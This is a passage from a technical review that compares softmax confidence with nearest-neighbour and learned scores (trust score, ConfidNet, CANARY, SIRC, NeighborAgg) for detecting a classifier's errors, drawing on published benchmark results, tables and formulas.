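| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.2 | 87.9 | 92.1 | 48.4 | 41.8 | 53.7 |
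| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 87.2 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 73.6 |

The trust score beat softmax confidence only for the smallest network. Its lead in AUROC there was smaller than the variation between runs, but its 5-point lead in AUPR was not. It apparently placed more errors at the very bottom of the ranking without improving the overall order. On CIFAR-10 it was clearly worse, with an AURC of 0.0180, compared with 0.0127 for softmax confidence.

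Corbière and colleagues suggest that distances mean less when representations have many dimensions. This may explain why the trust score did worse on the larger networks, but not why its AUROC deficit was more than twice as large on CIFAR-10 as on CIFAR-100, since both used the same network design.

ConfidNet is trained in two stages to judge the classifier. In the first, it learns from the classifier's late activations as they are. In the second, it also retrains its own copy of the layers that produce them. On CIFAR-100, the AUPR after the first stage was 71.3%, the same as for softmax confidence, and the whole improvement came from the second stage. This suggests that the unchanged activations added little to softmax confidence. On MNIST, however, the first stage alone raised the convolutional network's AUPR from 36.1% to 44.5%, so late activations sometimes do contain more information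 about errors.

### Errors, noise and attacks

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) compared softmax confidence with the trust score on several kinds of wrong prediction. They also tested their own Introspection-Net, a three-layer network that uses the class scores to predict whether the classifier is right.

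Their MNIST classifier was 99.65% accurate, so it made only 35 errors on the 10,000 test images. To get more errors, they blacked out a 7-by-7-pixel patch of each image and kept the images the classifier then got wrong. They repeated the experiment with a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The table shows how well each score separated correct predictions from five kinds of wrong prediction, measured by AUROC in per cent. BIM is an adversarial attack that alters an image in small steps.

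| Wrong predictions | MNIST: softmax | MNIST: trust score | MNIST: Introspection-Net | CIFAR-10: softmax | CIFAR-10: trust score | CIFAR-10: Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched images | 86.3 | 86.5 | 87.8 | 67.6 | 65.8 | 69.8 |
| BIM attack | 76.0 | 89.9 | 95.8 | 14.4 | 56.1 | 97.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 24.1 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 98.4 | 99.9 |
| Uniform noise | 21.2 | 95.1 | 100.0 | 85.6 | 95.4 | 99.9 |
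| Pictures of clothing | 93.7 | 96.0 | 99.8 | 92.4 | 90.7 | 99.1 |

The three scores were within 4 points of one another on the patched images but differed widely on noise. An AUROC of 24.1% means that the MNIST classifier was usually more confident about Gaussian noise than about digits it recognised correctly. The trust score probably did better because its ratio is near 1 for inputs far from every class and much higher for a clear digit.

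Introspection-Net's near-perfect results on noise are less impressive because it had trained on 700 examples of each kind of wrong input in the test, while softmax confidence and the trust score were given none. The patched images are also only a substitute for natural errors. On CIFAR-10, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 67.6% for the patched images, far below the 91.2% that Corbière and colleagues measured on unaltered test images with a different network.

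### Medical images

The largest test of the trust score used medical data. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared softmax confidence with the trust score, ConfidNet, ensembles and several other methods on six datasets:

- PathMNIST, patches of colon tissue in nine classes
- TissueMNIST, kidney cells in eight classes
- OrganAMNIST, slices of abdominal CT scans in 11 classes
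- BUSI, breast ultrasound scans that are normal or show a benign or malignant tumour
- RSNA, chest X-rays with or without signs of pneumonia
- EyePACS, photographs of the retina with or without sight-threatening diabetic disease

The classifiers were residual networks, and most results cover five training runs. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers trained the networks with the same regularisation for every score and measured AUROC instead of risk-coverage curves. No method consistently beat softmax confidence. Tests of the methods that need less computation, including the trust score, on two other network designs led to the same conclusion.

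The trust score did much worse than softmax confidence on TissueMNIST and RSNA but did well on the other datasets. Bernhardt and colleagues mapped the penultimate-layer representations in two dimensions and found that the classes overlapped more in those two datasets. Overlap would be expected to hurt a score that compares distances to classes, so plotting the representations may be an easy check before using the score. However, six datasets are too few to establish a rule, and BUSI has only about 156 test images.

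Softmax confidence was far from adequate for finding errors. Its AUROC was above 75% on every dataset, but it still missed a large share of errors on most datasets, even at a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of correct predictions as errors.

### Distance to the k-th nearest example

Sun and colleagues proposed a simpler neighbour score in 2022, for out-of-distribution detection. It scales each penultimate representation z(x) to length 1 and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

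$$d_k(x)=\lVert z(x)-z_{(k)}\rVert$$

A large distance means the input is unfamiliar. Unlike the trust score and DkNN, this score uses neither the neighbours' labels nor the classifier's prediction.

Suppose a classifier that knows only cats and dogs receives three photographs and predicts "cat" for each. With k = 5, the results might be:

| Photograph | Distances to the five nearest examples | Their labels | d₅ | Softmax confidence |
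|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear cat | 0.10, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.25 | 5 cats | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| blurred animal, cat or dog | 0.12, 0.14, 0.17, 0.19, 0.21 | 3 cats, 2 dogs | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| lorry | 0.81, 0.84, 0.86, 0.88, 0.90 | 5 cats | 0.90 | 0.97 |

A threshold that rejects photographs with d₅ above 0.5 rejects the lorry, which softmax confidence would accept. But d₅ ranks the blurred animal as the most reliable of the three, because the training data contain many similar blurred photographs. Collecting more of them would reduce the distance further without making the animal easier to identify. Softmax confidence flags the blurred animal, and a count of the neighbours' labels would too.

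An ordinary test set contains no unrelated images such as lorries, so the distance can find errors there only if they tend to lie where training examples are sparse. Errors on unusual poses or rare breeds may lie in such regions, but errors on ambiguous inputs of a common kind do not.

### Good at unfamiliar inputs, worse at errors

Jaeger and colleagues found the same contrast with Mahalanobis distance, the method in their benchmark closest to a neighbour-based score. It measures how far an input lies from the nearest class average, adjusting for how much the activations vary in each direction. Softmax confidence did best overall across the benchmark's six collections, which include wildlife photographs and tissue slides. The benchmark included no neighbour-based score, so it did not directly test the trust score or DkNN.

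On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, Mahalanobis distance had a higher (worse) AURC than softmax confidence on all six ordinary test sets. On CIFAR-100, the values, multiplied by 1,000, were 21.4 for Mahalanobis distance and 14.2 for softmax confidence. When the test images showed new varieties of known classes, the values were 158 and 70. But when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, whose classes the network had not learned, Mahalanobis distance did better, at 219 compared with 238.

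In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) tested many more scores. They used a convolutional network trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on a larger image collection. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (with either its 100 classes or its broader superclasses), and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In each setting, they ranked the scores and used statistical tests to find the top group of scores that did not differ significantly from one another.

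For errors on ordinary test images, scores computed from the class probabilities dominated the top groups for both networks. These scores included softmax confidence and generalised entropy, which measures how spread out the largest probabilities are. In one CIFAR-10 example that pooled results from three training methods, however, the top group consisted of generalised entropy and the confidence scores those methods learn, including ConfidNet's. Softmax confidence was in the second group, level with a score that measures how well an input matches the final layer's weights for a class.

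The one neighbour-based score in the study was Nearest Neighbor Guidance, or NNGuide. It starts from the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated class scores, with high values for familiar inputs. If s(x) is that score and x₁ to x_k are the chosen training examples, then

$$\text{NNGuide}(x)=s(x)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}s(x_i)\cos\big(z(x),z(x_i)\big)$$

The method chooses the k training examples with the largest products inside the sum. An unfamiliar input with high class scores gets a lower value if no confident training example lies in a similar direction.

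NNGuide was often in the top group for detecting images from other collections with the convolutional network, but other methods did best with the transformer. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to how the two networks represent images. The convolutional network's representations of training images clustered tightly around their class averages, while the transformer's retained structure from its earlier training. NNGuide also uses the classifier's class scores, so its success does not show that neighbours alone would work as well. The study did not include the trust score, DkNN or plain k-th-neighbour distance.

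### Counting neighbours within a radius

*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025) accepts a prediction if at least N training images lie within a distance L of the input, or equivalently, if the N-th nearest training image is no further away than L. Varying L therefore ranks inputs by their N-th-neighbour distance, so the study tests how well that distance detects errors.

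They looked for neighbours among the ImageNet training images and applied the rule to six ImageNet classifiers. They measured distances using separate image models rather than the classifiers' own activations. The best of these models was usually the larger of two versions of DINOv2, which had learned from 142 million unlabelled images. The researchers chose N and L using three-quarters of ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the ImageNet classes. They then tested on the remaining quarter and on about 10,000 ObjectNet images of objects that belong to ImageNet classes.

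Kazanskii and Kasianov's measure, normalised confidence gain, compares the accuracy of the accepted predictions with the classifier's overall accuracy, at coverages from 10% to 100%. It is 0 if predictions are accepted in random order and would be 1 if every accepted prediction were right at every coverage. For one classifier, DeiT-Base, the gain was 0.449 on the held-out ImageNet-V2 images and 0.214 on ObjectNet. Distance to training examples therefore helps to find errors, at least in a strong representation. But they did not report the same measure for softmax confidence, so the result does not show which is better.

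They did compare the methods at out-of-distribution detection, treating all ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet images as foreign. One of the methods was ODIN, which divides the class scores by a temperature and slightly alters the input before taking the largest softmax probability. For the ResNet-101 classifier, the best settings were a temperature of 1 and no alteration, which make ODIN identical to softmax confidence. Its AUROC was 62.3% on ImageNet-V2 and 88.9% on ObjectNet, compared with 58.7% and 85.1% for neighbour distance. The two scores used different networks, so this comparison is rough.

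Detecting out-of-distribution images also differs from finding errors. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would reject all the held-out ImageNet-V2 images, including the roughly 70% that DeiT-Base classified correctly. Neighbour distance barely separated ImageNet-V2 from ImageNet, but it still helped to rank the errors within ImageNet-V2.

### Why the comparisons disagree

AURC also reflects the classifier's accuracy, so it can favour a different method than AUROC does. On CIFAR-100, Corbière and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random activations switched off and averages the outputs. Dropout had a lower AUROC than ConfidNet (86.7% compared with 87.2%) but a better AURC (0.1014 compared with 0.1085). Subtracting the excess AURC gives the AURC of a perfect ranking, which was 0.0550 for dropout and 0.0613 for ConfidNet. That difference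 of 0.0063, about nine-tenths of dropout's lead, comes from accuracy, because averaging over the runs improved the classifier itself. AURC is suited to choosing a whole system, while AUROC describes how well a score ranks the errors of a given classifier.

The same problem exaggerates the drop in Kazanskii and Kasianov's results between ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. DeiT-Base was right on 69.6% of the ImageNet-V2 images but only 26.9% of the ObjectNet images. Even a perfect ranking includes errors once coverage exceeds accuracy, so the highest possible gain was about 0.81 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.43 on ObjectNet. The measured gains were 55% and 50% of those limits, so the ranking was only slightly worse on ObjectNet.

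Rounding can also make softmax confidence look weak. When one class score is far above the others, a computer may round its probability to exactly 1, so predictions that should have different ranks become tied. Jaeger and colleagues found that this happened to 82% of their transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10 with 32-bit numbers, the usual setting. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 85.9% to 94.9%. An example-based score with an AUROC of 90% would therefore beat softmax confidence computed with 32-bit numbers but not with 64-bit numbers.

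The number of classes affects out-of-distribution detection and error detection differently. If a dataset has many similar classes, such as breeds of dog, a familiar photograph may get low softmax confidence because several breeds are plausible. The low confidence is a false alarm in out-of-distribution detection but a reasonable warning of a possible error. The number of classes can also change which method does best. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's tests of error detection, the best methods without dropout averaging beat the best methods with it on CIFAR-10 but lost to them on TinyImageNet.

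Results for example-based scores also depend on which network and layer researchers use to measure distance. For DeiT-Base on ImageNet-V2, the confidence gain was 0.449 with the larger DINOv2 model and 0.194 with MobileNet-V2, a small network trained on ImageNet. The classifier, its errors and the training examples were the same in both cases. A poor result for the trust score in one layer of one network is therefore weak evidence against nearest-neighbour scores in general, and a good result with a separate model may be due more to that model than to the neighbours.

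Tuning a method on data that resemble the test data gives it an advantage it may not have in use. Introspection-Net is the extreme case, since its training data included every kind of failure in its test. Kazanskii and Kasianov tuned their rule on ImageNet-V2, so the ObjectNet result better indicates how it would work on images from a new source. Softmax confidence needs no tuning, unlike some of the alternatives.

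Finally, a benchmark may count foreign inputs as errors, since a classifier cannot name a class it has never learned. AUROC compares each wrong prediction with the correct ones, so if a test contains two kinds of wrong prediction in equal numbers, the overall AUROC is the average of their separate AUROCs. In Aigrain and Detyniecki's CIFAR-10 results, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 67.6% on patched images, compared with 65.8% for the trust score. Adding an equal number of uniform-noise images would put the trust score ahead, with 80.6% compared with 76.6%. Adding handwritten digits instead, on which softmax confidence had 92.6% and the trust score 89.0%, would keep softmax confidence ahead, with 80.1% compared with 77.4%.

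## Whether neighbour information adds anything once softmax is known

On images, the trust score and other distance-based scores are usually worse than softmax confidence at ranking errors. They could still be worth computing if they catch errors that softmax confidence misses. There is a general argument that they mostly don't, and a few studies have tested this by combining the two kinds of score.

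### The argument for overlap

The argument concerns distances measured in the penultimate representation and has four steps:

1. The final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the penultimate activations. Softmax confidence therefore already depends on the representation in which one would look for neighbours.
2. Training raises the score of the correct class above the others. This concentrates the differences between classes in the directions that the final layer's weights pick out.
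3. Two representations are then far apart mainly because they belong to different classes, so distances mostly measure these same differences.
4. An input close to the cats and far from the dogs gets a high "cat" score as well as a high trust score. The distances repeat what softmax confidence already shows.

The first step is true of any network with a linear final layer. The second is plausible, and Shin and Kim (2026) call it an expectation in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. The third can fail even if the second holds, because images of one class also differ in pose, background and lighting. Suppose a representation has 768 dimensions and two classes lie 4 apart in one of them. If inputs vary with a standard deviation of only 0.2 in each of the other 767, those dimensions add about 61 to the average squared distance between two inputs, and the class difference adds 16. Distances would then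 mostly measure variation unrelated to class, so the overlap is strong only if the variation within classes is small.

### Neural collapse

Training can make the variation within classes very small. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three network designs on seven image collections and continued long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. They observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

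- The representations of training images from the same class converge on the class average.
- The class averages become equally far from the overall average and equally far from each other.
- The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
- The network comes to predict the class whose average is nearest.

The last change follows from the others. Let h be an input's representation, μ_c the average of class c and μ_G the overall average. If the weights line up with the class averages, the score of class c is α(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ(h − μ_G) plus a constant that is the same for every class. Expanding the squared distance from h to μ_c produces the same product, and because all class averages are equally far from μ_G, the remaining terms cancel when two classes are compared:

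$$z_c-z_{c'}=\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(\lVert h-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2-\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2\Big)$$

The class with the highest score is therefore the one with the nearest average. Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between class scores, so in a fully collapsed network one could compute softmax confidence from the distances to the class averages.

Even if softmax confidence is computed from squared distances to the class averages, a distance-based score could rank inputs differently. Suppose one input is 1 from the cat average and 2 from the dog average, and another is 9.5 from the cat average and 10 from the dog average. The differences between the squared distances are 3 and 9.75, so softmax confidence is higher for the second input. A trust score uses the ratios of the distances, which are 2 and 1.05, so it is higher for the first. The ratio partly reflects that the second input is far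 from both classes, but softmax confidence does not.

Collapse holds only partly for new inputs. Papyan and colleagues found that the share of test images on which the network and the nearest-average rule predicted different classes fell towards zero during training. A distance score that works by flagging such disagreements would therefore flag few predictions by the end of training. But two scores can agree on every predicted class and still rank the predictions differently.

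The representations of test images do not collapse onto their class averages. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured the spread of image representations around their class averages relative to the spread of the averages themselves. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, this ratio approached zero on the training images but not on the test images. Across several networks and five image datasets, the test ratio never became negligible, though it was smaller when the training set was larger.

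If test data collapsed completely, every input that the network called "cat" would have the same representation, and so the same softmax confidence and the same neighbours, making error detection impossible for both kinds of score. Both scores use the variation that remains in test data, and neural collapse doesn't determine how much of it they share. Collapse on the training data, however, makes the choice of distance matter less. If the stored cat examples all lie near one point, an input is about as far from the nearest example as from the hundredth nearest or their average.

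### What a single confidence value leaves out

Neighbour information may still add something because softmax confidence condenses hundreds of activations into one number. Shin and Kim point out that a small change in an input's representation affects its confidence only if the change goes partly along the gradient of the confidence. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 penultimate activations, there are 767 dimensions at right angles to the gradient, and small changes within them hardly alter the confidence. Two photographs with a confidence of 0.95 can therefore differ greatly in how much they resemble the training images.

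This shows there is room for a second score, but the number 767 is weak evidence of how useful one would be. The count is the same for any smooth single-number score, including a neighbour distance, and much of the variation may be unrelated to errors. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the argument gives only a necessary condition. To find out which variation helps, they compared different ways of computing a distance and used the results to design a combined score called CANARY.

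### Which distances survive combination

Shin and Kim varied three choices in the design of a distance score:

- **Directions.** They removed the main patterns of variation from the representation with principal component analysis or with one of several kinds of autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input.
- **Distance.** They measured either the distance to near neighbours or a distance based on an assumed distribution, such as Mahalanobis distance.
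- **Reference examples.** They compared the input either with training examples of the predicted class or with the whole training set.

When the distance was used alone, the choice of reference examples mattered most. On ViT-B/16, comparing an input with training examples from its predicted class gave an AUROC 0.056 higher than comparing it with the whole training set. The choice of directions changed AUROC by 0.021 and the choice of distance by 0.015. After Shin and Kim combined the distances with softmax confidence, the advantage of using the predicted class shrank to about 0.002, and it was about as small on the other networks.

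This is the most direct evidence for the overlap argument. Closeness to the predicted class is informative, but softmax confidence already contains most of that information. The shrinkage is partly arithmetic, because softmax confidence has 95% of the weight in the ViT-B/16 combination, so changing the other score cannot matter much. But Shin and Kim chose that weight to maximise AUROC, so a distance that added more information should have received more weight.

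The remaining advantage mattered more on unusual images. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs selected because they are hard for classifiers, distances to the predicted class still improved on softmax confidence for every network. For ViT-B/16, however, the distance to the whole training set made the combination worse.

### How CANARY works

CANARY needs no further training of the network. Shin and Kim compute it as follows:

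1. Collect the penultimate representations of all training images that the network classifies correctly. Find their average μ and the 512 directions in which they vary most, which form the columns of a matrix V.
2. For a new input, subtract the average and remove the part of the representation that lies along those directions. What remains is the residual, r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(h(x) − μ). For ViT-B/16, it has 256 dimensions.
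3. Find the 100th nearest residual among the training images of the predicted class, and record the distance to it.
4. Convert this distance to a share s_r, the proportion of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert the softmax confidence to a share s_m in the same way, so that a high value again means a typical correct prediction.
5. Combine the two shares:

$$S(x)=w\ln s_m(x)+(1-w)\ln s_r(x)$$

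Each network has its own weight w, chosen to give the highest AUROC on ordinary validation images and then kept fixed for all other tests. Suppose image A has a higher softmax confidence than 60% of the correctly classified validation images, but only 1% of those images are further from their neighbours. For image B, the two shares are 40% and 50%. With w = 0.8, A scores −1.33 and B scores −0.87, so A's unusual residual puts it below B. With w = 0.95, the scores are −0.72 and −0.91, and A ranks above B, as it would under softmax confidence alone.

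The residual is meant to exclude the class differences that softmax confidence already measures. Shin and Kim conclude that a distance score avoids overlapping with softmax confidence only if one removes the main directions first, but another of their experiments suggests otherwise. They varied the number of removed directions from zero to 90% of the total, and the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021 on any of the five main networks. On Swin-B, another vision transformer, the change was below 0.001, while CANARY's average gain over softmax confidence was 0.0079. Per-class neighbour distances in the full representation could therefore provide most of that gain. As Shin and Kim explain, the class differences left in the distance add nothing once softmax confidence is known, but they apparently do little harm.

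### CANARY's results

Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet classifiers on 77 sets of altered or unusual images, for 385 test conditions. Of these sets, 75 came from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. The other two were ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The table gives the average AUROC over the 77 sets for three of the classifiers. Plain neighbour distance is the distance to the k-th nearest training example of any class.

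| Network | Softmax confidence | Trust score | Plain neighbour distance | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8262 | 0.4939 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8357 | 0.5251 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8073 | 0.6837 | 0.8406 |

Neither neighbour score beat softmax confidence alone on these three networks, but the combination did on all of them. The figures for plain neighbour distance are doubtful. Shin and Kim's results by type of image imply averages of about 0.73 for ConvNeXt-B and 0.76 for EfficientNet-B4, which are still below softmax confidence. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, they report an AUROC of 0.26 for the same score with one network. This is far below chance, and reversing the ranking would give 0.74, so the baseline may contain a mistake.

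CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 379 of the 385 conditions by AUROC and in 382 by excess AURC. Its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002. This is good evidence that the combination is safe to use on such images, but the count makes the benefit look larger than it is. On ViT-B/16, the average AUROC gain was 0.0008, which means that out of 10,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, CANARY would put about eight more in the right order than softmax would. The conditions are also closely related, since 375 are corruptions, and none uses ordinary, unaltered images.

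The gains were larger for networks whose softmax confidence predicted errors less well, a pattern Shin and Kim call the headroom law. The next table sorts the five networks by the AUROC of softmax confidence on ordinary ImageNet images and gives CANARY's gains in points.

| Network | Softmax AUROC, ordinary images | Weight w on softmax | Average gain, 77 sets | Gain on ImageNet-R | Gain on ObjectNet |
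|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 2.80 | 1.74 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 1.46 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Shin and Kim tested a second ViT-B/16 with different fine-tuning to check whether network design explained this pattern. Its softmax confidence had a lower AUROC on ordinary images, 0.8651, and CANARY's average gain was 0.42 points instead of 0.08, so design does not fully explain the pattern. But fine-tuning also changes the representation and the errors, so comparing one pair of networks cannot establish that weak softmax confidence causes the larger gain.

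For four of the five networks, CANARY gained most on ImageNet-R. This agrees with the substantial grouping loss that Perez-Lebel and colleagues measured on those images.

Shin and Kim designed both CANARY and the comparison, and they used ImageNet-A, one of the test sets, to analyse the design choices. ObjectNet is a fairer test because they held it out. CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence on ObjectNet for all five networks, but it had the best AUROC of the 20 methods for only one, EfficientNet-B4.

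Some scores that measure class differences also did better than we would expect from the overlap argument. On ImageNet-R, a score based on distance to the decision boundaries between classes beat CANARY on all five networks, even without softmax confidence added to it. On ConvNeXt-B, its AUROC was 0.8677, compared with 0.8519 for CANARY and 0.8373 for softmax confidence. The overlap between softmax confidence and class distances is therefore far from complete on unusual images.

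The trust score also did well on DINOv2, whose representation was learned without class labels. Averaging Shin and Kim's results over the 77 sets gives it an AUROC of about 0.854, the same as CANARY and slightly above softmax confidence at 0.852. This is only one network, but the result fits the overlap argument, because training without labels is not designed to push class differences into the directions that a final layer will use.

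### A combination that made error detection worse

In Gogulapati's *ShiftGuard* experiment, by contrast, adding a distance to softmax confidence and entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.9235 to 0.8814. The distance still contained some information about errors, averaging 0.558 for correct predictions and 0.714 for wrong ones. It also did not duplicate softmax confidence, since the rank correlation between the two was only about 0.39.

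Adding distance to entropy increased errors most, proportionally, among the most trusted predictions. When Gogulapati accepted the top 5,000 of the 10,000 test predictions, eight were wrong with entropy alone and 34 with the combination. At 8,000 accepted predictions, the error counts were 98 and 171. At 9,000, they were almost equal, at 281 and 286.

The way the logistic regression combines the scores may explain this pattern. Softmax confidence averaged 0.981 with a standard deviation of 0.074, and most values were just below 1. Confidences of 0.999 and 0.9999 can be far apart in the ranking, but they differ by only about 0.01 standard deviations, and their entropies are similarly close. An ordinary difference in distance can therefore outweigh these differences in confidence and entropy and reorder the most confident predictions almost at random. Gogulapati suggests this explanation but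 did not test it.

The drop to 0.8814 shows that this combination ranked predictions poorly, not that the distance had nothing to add, since a combination can always give the second score zero weight. CANARY avoids the crowding problem by converting both scores to shares, and it limits the possible damage by giving softmax confidence most of the weight. In one of Shin and Kim's tests on ViT-B/16, softmax confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.8537. Adding a reconstruction error as the second score gave 0.8492 with CANARY's formula, but 0.7521 when they multiplied softmax confidence by a factor based on that error.

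*ShiftGuard* also used a simpler measure than neighbour distance. Gogulapati measured how far an input was from the average of about 90 correctly classified images of the predicted class. A cat of a rare breed could be far from the average cat but close to other cats of the same breed, and only a neighbour distance would show that it is typical. The study used one dataset and one network trained with one random seed. Resampling the test images put the loss in AUROC between 0.035 and 0.049, so chance in the choice of test images does not explain the loss. Another training run could still give a different result.

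When labelled data are scarce, a worse ranking also reduces the share of predictions that can be accepted. Gogulapati used labelled calibration images to find acceptance thresholds that keep the error rate below 5% with a statistical guarantee. With 1,000 calibration images, the best threshold on entropy accepted 84.8% of the test predictions, compared with 80.6% for the best threshold on the three-score combination. With 250 images, entropy still accepted 70.8%, but no threshold on the combination met the guarantee.

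### Keeping the softmax ranking for familiar inputs

Another approach is to let the second score matter only when it is unusually low. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, did this with a formula they call SIRC, for Softmax Information Retaining Combination. Their aim was to reject inputs from unknown classes as well as ordinary errors. If S₁ is softmax confidence and S₂ is a second score that tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, then

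$$C=-(1-S_1)\big(1+e^{-b(S_2-a)}\big)$$

They set a to three standard deviations below the average of S₂ on familiar data and b to one divided by that standard deviation. For an input with an average S₂, the second factor is 1 + e⁻³, or 1.05, so the ranking of such inputs depends almost entirely on softmax confidence. If S₂ is five standard deviations below average, the factor is 1 + e², or 8.39. An input with that S₂ and a softmax confidence of 0.90 ranks as low as an input with an average S₂ and a confidence of 0.20.

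The formula has much less effect on the most confident errors. An input with a softmax confidence of 0.9999 and the same very low S₂ still ranks level with an average input at 0.9992. It would stay above most thresholds, however unfamiliar it looked.

Xia and Bouganis paired softmax confidence with each of two simple scores, neither of which uses neighbours or the predicted class. One is the total size of the penultimate-layer activations. The other is the length of the residual, the part of the representation outside the main directions of variation in the training data. They tested both with a ResNet trained on 200 ImageNet classes, which misclassified 19% of ordinary test images.

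For finding these ordinary errors, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 90.4%, while the size of the activations (48.1%) and the length of the residual (47.6%) were both close to chance. Combining either with softmax confidence through SIRC lowered the AUROC by less than 0.2 points. For inputs from unknown classes, adding the residual raised the average AUROC over nine collections from 91.0% to 92.6%. Almost all the benefit of such scores therefore comes when unfamiliar inputs occur. If a system met equal numbers of ordinary errors and inputs from unknown classes, adding the residual would raise the overall AUROC from about 90.7% to 91.4%.

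The improvement also varied with the kind of unfamiliar input. AUROC rose by 8.9 points for images of random noise but fell by 0.1 points for iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals. On those photographs, the residual alone had an AUROC of only 40.1%. The drop with SIRC was small because the second score has little effect on SIRC unless it is unusually low.

SIRC was less reliable in Shin and Kim's tests. It matched or beat softmax confidence on AUROC in 215 of the 385 conditions when it used the length of the residual as the second score, and its largest loss was 0.039. CANARY had a higher average on four of the five networks, and the two were nearly equal on ResNet-50. Comparing the residual with examples of the predicted class seems to help, although the two methods also combine their scores with different formulas.

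### Learning the combination

In *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network to combine the scores. Their method, NeighborAgg, finds the K nearest training examples in each class and converts each distance d to a similarity, exp(−d). With three classes and K = 3, this gives nine similarities. The network takes these and the classifier's class probabilities as input, and learns to predict the correct class on labelled validation data. The reliability score is the probability it gives to the class that the original classifier predicted.

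The main tests used tabular data, in which each input is a row of measurements. Xiong and colleagues measured distances between the original inputs, so the argument about penultimate representations does not apply. The table gives AUROC in per cent for three datasets, whose tasks are to recognise printed letters, identify land cover from satellite data, and predict whether credit card customers will default.

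| Dataset | Classifier | Classifier's confidence | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Logistic regression | 85.3 | 95.8 | 99.1 |
| Letters | Random forest | 93.9 | 91.0 | 96.5 |
| Letters | Neural network | 90.7 | 88.5 | 95.0 |
| Land cover | Logistic regression | 88.1 | 91.6 | 93.4 |
| Land cover | Random forest | 90.3 | 88.5 | 91.2 |
| Land cover | Neural network | 84.4 | 88.1 | 91.8 |
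| Card default | Logistic regression | 65.2 | 61.6 | 67.6 |
| Card default | Random forest | 68.9 | 59.7 | 69.3 |
| Card default | Neural network | 69.0 | 60.2 | 69.7 |

NeighborAgg beat both the classifier's confidence and the trust score in every row. Its gains over confidence are much larger than CANARY's, up to 13.8 points for logistic regression on letters. Logistic regression can only separate classes with flat boundaries, so neighbours can reveal patterns it cannot represent. The neighbours might be more useful here for making predictions than for checking them.

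Some of the improvement could come from the additional training on labelled data. Xiong and colleagues checked this by training versions of NeighborAgg that received only the class probabilities or only the neighbour similarities. With logistic regression and random forests, the full NeighborAgg beat both versions on all seven tabular datasets they tried. This is good evidence that neighbour information adds value, because the probabilities-only version had the same additional training and received every class probability, not just the largest. For the neural network on letters, however, temperature scaling alone achieved most of NeighborAgg's improvement. It raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 90.7% to 93.8%, compared with 95.0% for NeighborAgg.

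NeighborAgg's learned weights are harder to interpret. On the land-cover data, it tended to give less weight to the classifier's probability for classes where it gave more to the neighbours, with a correlation of −0.90. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that the two sources complement each other. But the correlation could also arise if the sources overlap, because a model can then shift weight from one to the other without losing much accuracy.

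In Xiong and colleagues' image experiments, which measured distances in a learned representation, NeighborAgg did little better than the trust score. Both had an AUROC of 96.4% on MNIST, compared with 90.5% for softmax confidence. On CIFAR-10, NeighborAgg had 87.5%, the trust score 87.0% and softmax confidence 83.7%, and the first two differed by less than the variation between runs. Corbière and colleagues, using convolutional networks, found that softmax confidence did better than the trust score on both datasets. Softmax confidence had a much lower AUROC in Xiong and colleagues' experiments (83.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.2% in Corbière and colleagues'), so there was more room for neighbour information to improve on it.

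## Cases in which the training examples mislead

Neighbouring training examples add useful information to softmax confidence only if they reveal the error. They can also mislead, by supporting a wrong prediction or making a correct one look unreliable. Few studies have compared softmax confidence, the trust score, DkNN and influence-based support on the same hard cases, so some of the comparisons in this section are inferences from how each score works.

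### Inputs that look typical of the wrong class

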